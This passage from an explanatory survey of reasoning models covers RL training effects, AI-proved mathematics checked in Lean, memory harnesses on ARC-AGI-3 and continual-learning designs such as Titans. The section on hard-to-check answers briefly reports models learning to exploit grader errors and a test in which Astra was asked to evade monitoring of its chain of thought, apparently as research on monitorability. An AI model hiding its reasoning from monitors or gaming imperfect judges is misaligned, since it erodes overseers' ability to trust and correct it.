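Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices responsible for the improvement. They used a base model with 4 billion weights and a copy trained with GRPO, and tested both on 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

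| Method | Problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, favouring text it already considers likely at selected positions | 9.8% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Using the trained model's choices at 4% of positions recovered about 90% of the gain, so the base model could evidently already do most of what the solutions required. But making the base model favor its existing top choices more strongly did not help, so reinforcement learning had changed some important choices as well as strengthening existing ones. A token from the trained model can also change everything the base model writes after it, and the combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice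 the length of the base model's own.

Training also made the answers less varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Someone who can check answers may therefore prefer the combination, though it has to run two models for every token.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its single-attempt score rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The trained model also solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest on kinds of task that were unfamiliar to the starting model.

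Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the question with invented functions that transform strings of letters. They first taught a model the individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised together and did better on longer combinations. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do, which lets it build chains of steps it could not build before.

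Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and training raises the success rate for each step from 60% to 95%. The chance of completing the solution rises from about one in 4.5 million to 21%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach before. With ten steps, the same training raises the chance from 0.6% to 60%. In a test with 256 attempts, the base model would then probably produce at least one correct solution, so the ability would not count as new. A model that gives every token some probability could in principle write any proof by chance, so saying that a base model already had an ability means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

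*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the experiments disagree. It used artificial problems to control what the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Training on problems that were too easy made the model more reliable at solving what it already could, and problems far beyond its ability produced no rewards to learn from.

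### The Illusion of Thinking and its replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple disputed the idea that these chains amount to general reasoning. They tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

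On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. Reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not noticeably change the size at which they failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to greater complexity.

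In a short reply with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author, Alex Lawsen blamed the tests. He argued that a list of all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would not fit in the permitted output, and that models could write a program to generate the moves when asked for one. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles the models had failed had no solution. Lawsen later called the reply a joke paper, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

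Neither objection accounts for all the failures. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 moves, which fit in the output, and one model failed after about four moves of a river crossing that has an 11-move solution. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the tests, asking for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The models still began to fail at around eight disks, but they handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

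A small, steady error rate would also produce a sudden collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 15 disks practically never. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) asked for one move at a time and took a vote on each. Their system solved 20 disks, a sequence of 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. This shows that a system built from such models can execute a strategy reliably well past the point of collapse, but not that the model could discover the strategy, which the researchers supplied.

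The Apple study is still good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in one chain of thought. It is weak evidence about today's models, and even weaker evidence that written reasoning is an illusion.

### Mathematics as a test of reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test made up of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. Each score is the model's best at any effort setting, so it includes generous test-time compute. Only the final answer is checked, so a model can get credit for a correct answer it reached through a flawed argument.

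Results on open problems are stronger evidence. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous bound was 240, and before that it had stood at 246 for more than a decade.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, from roughly 4,000 problems attempted, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is a little over 9% of the problems if each family answers one. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. On average, a result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

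There are nearly ten failures for every success, so the method of telling them apart matters. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step by fixed symbolic rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean, says that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

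A Lean check guarantees only the statement in the code, which may differ from the claim in the paper. Xena illustrates this with a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The code also allows zero, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement, but no proof of it could pass. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

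The same distinction applies to OpenAI's newest result, on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean accepted a proof that the conjecture has a counterexample, which is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six manuscripts go further, stating for example that there are infinitely many such spaces.

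The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the most thorough check. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026 that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds:

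- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, which experts had already examined.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

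Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the conclusion is not among the code's assumptions.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. He says he steered the work towards combining two ideas and found the right setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but had found a new result about the zeta function's zeros.

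In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have found it alone, and that AGI would not have needed a mathematician's guidance. This is a fair reading of this one proof, but it is less persuasive as a general claim about AI mathematics, since OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems from single prompts.

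These results show that language models can do more than repeat or lightly edit solutions they have seen. They do not settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because nobody has published the base models' success rates on the same problems. Alpöge says the Riemann proof builds on an older argument by Stepanov and combines it with ideas from elsewhere in number theory. A new combination of known ideas is compatible with both sides' theories, and much of human mathematics also fits that description.

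### Where answers are hard to check

Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, says he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Without a definite test, training has no exact reward and the system cannot reliably choose among its attempts. Developers can use human raters or another model as a judge, but both make mistakes, and training may teach a model to exploit those mistakes.

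OpenAI's own figures are consistent with slower progress on tasks without definite answers. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. On HealthBench Professional, in which a model grades answers to medical questions, it rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%, and OpenAI's internal design tasks showed a similarly small gain. The comparison is rough because the tests use different scales and a perfect score may not be attainable in medicine or design. Astra also does not lead on every test with definite answers. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1.

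No kernel can check which mathematical questions are worth asking or whether a proof helps anyone understand the subject. The Riemann proof would fill more than 250,000 pages, and when it was released, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Alpöge had not yet written a formal paper. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warns that rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

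If people can't check an answer directly, they might try to check the reasoning behind it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only final answers was not enough to ensure that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, or that a second model can work out the answer from that reasoning alone. Researchers tested the first property by cutting the chain short and measuring how much the answer changed. In tests that involved asking the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

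## Memory outside the weights: context, summaries and notes

A deployed language model's weights normally stay fixed, so it must store what it finds out during a task elsewhere. AIXI, which has unlimited computation, keeps and consults its entire history. A working system has to choose what to keep, and in 2026 that choice changed some models' scores by tens of percentage points with their weights unchanged.

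### The context window and its cache

The simplest place to keep information is the context window, which holds the user's instructions, the model's earlier replies and the results of any tools it has used, word for word. For every token in the window, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it passes on to them. These numbers don't change as the text grows, so the server saves them in an attention cache instead of recomputing them for each new token.

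The cache of attention data takes up a lot of memory. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each, one token takes about 328 kilobytes, and a 175,000-token conversation takes 57 gigabytes. Each new token also takes more work as the text grows, because attention usually compares it with everything before it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that had to play the ARC-AGI-3 games on a single graphics card. Frieder moved the cache to the computer's ordinary memory and kept it there while the agent used a tool, so the model had less text to reprocess afterwards.

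According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. An agent's history of 175,000 tokens therefore costs $1.40 per move if the model processes it afresh and 7 cents if it comes from the cache. The saving depends on the start of the text staying the same, because each token's key and value depend on the tokens before it. If the harness deletes the oldest message, the server has to reprocess everything after it.

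A model can also fail to use information that is still in its context window. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them. OpenAI reports scores of 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, the reported scores fall to 73.8% for Sol and 96.3% for Astra.

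### Retained reasoning and compaction

Reasoning models write a private chain of thought before a reply or tool call. A harness can keep these chains in the conversation, so that the model's earlier plans and rejected ideas stay in its context, or discard them and keep only the visible replies. Keeping them fills the context window faster, but discarding them can cost more because the model may have to generate the same reasoning again. GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost $40 per million, 100 times the price of reading them from the cache.

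A long task eventually fills the context window. One solution is truncation, in which the harness deletes the oldest messages. The model doesn't have to write a summary, but the server has to rebuild the cache for the remaining text. The model also loses everything in the deleted messages, including any instructions or early discoveries.

Compaction replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, and the model continues from there. The model has to write the summary, and the server has to build a new cache for it. The summary keeps the main points but loses detail. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. These losses accumulate because each summary is based partly on the one before. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

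### Notes, files and searchable histories

An agent that can write files can store information outside its context window and read it back later. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has had an experimental feature of this kind since GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. Astra keeps notes from one context window to the next, so it doesn't have to summarize the same details repeatedly. It can also search its earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it left out of the notes.

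Frieder's agent uses files to learn about a game. It tests its ideas with short series of actions and records the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out, and scripts it can reuse. It is not trained on the test games. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open-source model that Frieder compressed to fit the hardware.

Notes leave out whatever the model did not record, and they can preserve mistakes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games from May 2026, shows how a mistaken belief can survive an apparent success. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this error. The second level required the character to push objects and match shapes, but Opus used its theory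 to plan a click on each target and never recovered. A better memory would not have corrected the error, because it would have preserved the false theory too.

A searchable record removes the need to decide in advance what will matter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in that year's paper competition with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete history of its observations and actions. The record keeps everything, but the model has to search it to benefit. Suppose a switch made a faint change on the far side of the grid at move 12. At move 900, the model will find this only if it looks for an earlier event that explains the current state of the grid. Each search also takes time, and its results take up space in the context window.

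### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit left room for at most 42 complete grids of 4,096 cells each, while a game can last for hundreds of moves.

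OpenAI ran the same model but kept its private reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction at 175,000 tokens. That threshold is close to the old limit because nearly every character in a grid is one token. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

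Because the scoring squares action efficiency, Sol could have achieved the same rise by finishing the same levels in 41% fewer actions, without completing three times as many levels. Some of the improvement did come from reaching new levels. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI observed that when Sol had access to its earlier reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Compaction improved the score further. OpenAI published only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

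The result also depends on training. OpenAI trained Sol to work with its private reasoning retained and its long conversations summarised, so the official harness removed something the model had been trained to use. A model trained to put its conclusions into visible notes might have lost much less.

Other software raised Sol's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report 95.35% on the public games with the same model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against the recorded history and use the program to plan. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which somewhat inflates the figure compared with OpenAI's. Still, the gap is too large for memory settings alone to be the best explanation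 of Sol's lower score.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as carrying forward notes the model has selected. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts longer conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

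| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

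Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, which was also cheaper at every setting. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and reasoning level with both harnesses. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

Reasoning effort made a large difference to Astra's score with the standard harness and very little with the adapter. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. With effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. This suggests that much of the benefit came from preserving the rest of the conversation, although ARC Prize did not test this separately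 from preserving the reasoning.

With the adapter, more reasoning also made the run cheaper, probably because better plans took fewer moves and so fewer requests to the model. The differences between the adapter scores are too small to show that one effort setting is better than another.

The change of harness accounts for only part of the progress since GPT-5.6 Sol. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points without the adapter. Better memory then added another 37 points, bringing Astra's score to 99.9%. Many people compared that score directly with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses.

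### Actions compared with people

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for their skill at puzzles. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to solve the games would still need more exploration than people. It now finds that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

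This measure counts how much experience of the game a player needs and excludes the cost of thinking. The Astra run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game across 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra needed fewer moves than people but cost more than 20 times as much per game.

### Astra's symbolic notes

Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. In one game it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" to record the level and the position of a rotating hub. It also noted the lengths of several mechanisms and the coordinates of the controls that changed them, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another game, a single line gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way the player faced. A line like this stores the facts needed for the next few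 moves in a tiny fraction of the roughly 4,000 tokens a full grid takes.

ARC Prize calls the notation an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it played, rather than a complete programming language. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, considers it vindication. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that the model creates and manipulates symbolic world models, and that the key question is still how robust this ability is. The notes are good evidence that Astra can use symbols to keep track of a game. They do not show whether the network represents the game in a similar form internally, since it could produce tidy notes from a much less tidy representation.

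ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for guards on patrol. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Files like these store procedures as well as facts, so the model can rerun a procedure without repeating the reasoning that led to it. ARC Prize treats these results separately from its comparison with people because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

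### Which harness gives the fairer test?

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying its official scores use a standardised setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

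ARC Prize gave a fuller defence of the standard harness in September. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A shared minimal interface also makes it easier to compare companies' models, because no model gets help from its company's own software.

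OpenAI argues that no test measures a model in isolation, because every score depends partly on the choice of settings, and using a generic harness is also a choice. It recommends comparing models with the settings that its customers use in ChatGPT and Codex. It adds that the two changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, unlike harnesses that people have built around the rules of known games.

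OpenAI's argument is convincing for someone choosing a product, because a score obtained without a product's normal memory is a poor guide to how that product will perform. The comparison with people also favours the adapter, since human players remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

ARC Prize's test answers the narrower but still worthwhile question of whether a model can recognise what it will need later and record it in a form it can use. Anyone can also read the notes in the standard harness, whereas ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning state that the adapter passes back to Astra.

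The choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% with the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, which is better than making either one the official score.

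With the adapter, the leading models score so close to 100% that the games no longer distinguish them well. The standard scores still leave room for improvement, and future models may close the gap simply by taking better notes.

### Remembering a game and learning from it

Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so the 37-point difference is strong evidence that memory during a task can determine whether a model succeeds. It is much weaker evidence about lasting learning. In the standard harness, Astra's notes last only for the current game and its weights don't change over all 55 games, so nothing it works out about guards in one maze carries over to the next game.

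ARC Prize could test for lasting learning by letting a model keep its files from one game to the next, then comparing it on new games with a copy that starts with empty files. If the model with saved files needed fewer actions, its experience would have helped it with unfamiliar games. The size of the benefit would depend on whether the files contained general lessons, such as how to test an unknown control, or only solutions to old games.

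A model with fixed weights has to find and reread the relevant notes in every new session. As the collection grows, the model becomes more likely to miss the right note or follow an outdated one. Training the model on its experience could remove the need to look things up, but changing the weights can also damage skills it already has.

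## Learning from experience after pretraining

Continual learning means learning new things during use without forgetting old ones. A language model can do some of this by keeping notes, but practice does not alter the network itself. Fortune (2026) lists several new companies that hope to change that, including Adaption Labs and Core Automation, which a former senior OpenAI researcher founded.

Ben Goertzel, one of the early AGI researchers, sees fixed weights as a major limitation. He argues in Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* that a transformer returns to its original parameters with each new interaction and learns nothing meaningful from earlier ones. Because nothing moves from such a model's context window into its weights, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare it in *Nested Learning* to a person with anterograde amnesia,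 who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

Developers freeze the weights because further training tends to go wrong. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that new data usually affects a trained network too much or too little. When there is a lot of new data, the common remedy has been to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

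### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting happens because the same weights hold both old and new knowledge. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by weights of 1 and 0 and adds the results. It correctly gives 1 for the input (1, 0). A new example requires the input (1, 1) to give 0, but the network gives 1. The smallest correction changes the weights to 0.5 and −0.5, and the old input now gives 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 1 and −1 would have fitted both examples, so the network had enough capacity. It forgot because the correction used only the new example.

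Alternating between the two examples during training would lead to weights of 1 and −1, but it would require storing the old data and repeatedly returning to it. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. It can happen even if nobody needs the old skills any more.

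### The continual backpropagation experiments

Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, trained neural networks on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. The 1,000 kinds of object allow about half a million pairs. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so falling scores meant that the networks were learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

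In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds the network began to fall behind one trained from scratch on the same images, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting can't be the main explanation, because the network kept training on the old kinds too.

The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they contributed almost nothing to its output.

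Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training by occasionally replacing the least useful units. It keeps a running score *u* for each hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here *h* is the unit's output, and the sum covers the weights on its outgoing connections. If a unit outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A unit that usually outputs zero, or has tiny outgoing weights, gets a low score. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. New units are exempt from replacement for a while because they start with a score of zero. In the 100-object experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates.

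This small change eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-object experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. The robot kept improving throughout 50 million steps when the change was combined with a slight penalty on large weights.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component in addition to gradient descent, but their own results are less clear-cut. On the ImageNet tasks, a simple penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, also preserved plasticity and let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well for the robot, where it made the weights so small that the robot could not settle on good behaviour.

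The experiments also leave open how much plasticity loss matters for language models. Dohare and colleagues used much smaller networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. In a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. Plasticity loss may not appear over just a few tasks, and a language model typically goes through only a few stages of training. The problem would matter much more for a model that kept updating its weights for years.

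Later work has looked for causes and other remedies. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity. Such networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper explores ways to give more capable networks some of this ability. No single explanation is accepted yet. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites separate studies of several possible causes, including dormant units and the curvature of the error surface.

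### Titans: a memory network that learns during use

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google Research design in which one part of the model keeps learning while it reads. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text. A small neural network stores information about earlier text by updating its own weights. A third set of parameters holds general knowledge about the task and stays fixed.

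As in attention, the model turns each token into a key and a value. The memory network M learns to produce the value vₜ when it receives the key kₜ. Its error is the squared distance between its output and the correct value:

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction and rate at which this error grows as the memory's weights change. Behrouz and colleagues call it "surprise", because it tends to be large when a token doesn't fit what the memory has stored. The update has two steps:

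Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change to the memory's weights. The factor θ sets how strongly the current token affects this change, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much old memory fades. The model computes θ, η and α from the current token, using rules that it learned in ordinary training and that stay fixed during use.

For example, suppose a memory has a single weight *m* and outputs *m* times the key. If *m* starts at 0, the key and value are both 1, θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and there is no fading, the error is (0 − 1)² = 1 and its gradient is −2, so S is 0.2 and *m* rises to 0.2. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is −1.6, so S is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.26 and *m* rises to 0.46. The carried-over part, 0.5 × 0.2, lets the memory keep recording after a surprising event, when the following tokens matter but are no longer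 surprising themselves. If α were 0.1 at the second step, the old 0.2 would first fade to 0.18 and *m* would end at 0.44.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on 15 or 30 billion tokens. The largest had about one-ninetieth as many weights as Chinchilla. They compared Titans with transformers and with several designs that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size, including Mamba2, DeltaNet and TTT. At the largest size, the two best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model.

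The advantage was much larger in long texts. In one test, models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. The best version of Titans found it 95.2% of the time, while Mamba2, DeltaNet and TTT never did. An ablation also supports the update rule. On a long-context test, the memory network alone scored 92.7%, but 87.1% without the carried-over surprise and 85.6% without fading.

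### An independent test of Titans

*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the Titans design because Google had not released the code and the original description left several choices unclear. It then compared the rebuilt version with established models on three tasks.

| Task and measure | Established model | Titans | Titans without its memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
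| Filling in missing words in news articles, accuracy | 5.58% | 5.51% | 5.23% |
| Predicting the next film a person will watch, ranking score (higher is better) | 0.445 | 0.437 | 0.342 |
| Forecasting temperatures, squared error (lower is better) | 0.493 | 0.487, using only the memory network | – |

Titans performed worse without its memory network in both tasks where Di Nepi and colleagues removed it, but the full model did not consistently beat the established models. They attribute much of the shortfall to their hardware, which forced them to split the input into short chunks. Their texts were also only 128 to 512 tokens long, so the study provides little evidence of how Titans performs on the very long texts Google designed it for.

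Their last experiment bears more directly on continual learning. They trained the model on 30% of a news collection, then froze everything except the memory network, which kept learning. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered it. They suggest that the frozen parts may have been unable to use what the changing memory stored.

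Titans' memory isn't designed to last beyond the current text. *ATLAS* (2025), a successor to Titans, acknowledges that once the memory is cleared, typically no learning or skill carries over to a new, independent context. Titans therefore offers a different way to handle a long context, but it does not let a model gain experience over months of work.

### Nested Learning: memories that change at different speeds

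*Nested Learning* tries to make what a model learns last longer. Its authors observe that a transformer has memory at two extremes. Attention takes in every new token, while the ordinary layers that hold most of its knowledge never change after training. They propose filling the gap with a chain of layers that learn at different speeds. A layer with chunk size C keeps its weights θ fixed for C tokens, then corrects them all at once:

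θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ∇L(θ; xₜ)

The sum covers the last C tokens, L is the prediction error, and η sets the size of the correction. Over 8,192 tokens, a layer with a chunk size of 512 updates 16 times and one with a chunk size of 2,048 updates four times. The fast layers adapt quickly, while the slow ones keep older knowledge after the fast ones have overwritten it. In some versions, the slow layers can also pass that knowledge back by setting the fast layers' initial weights.

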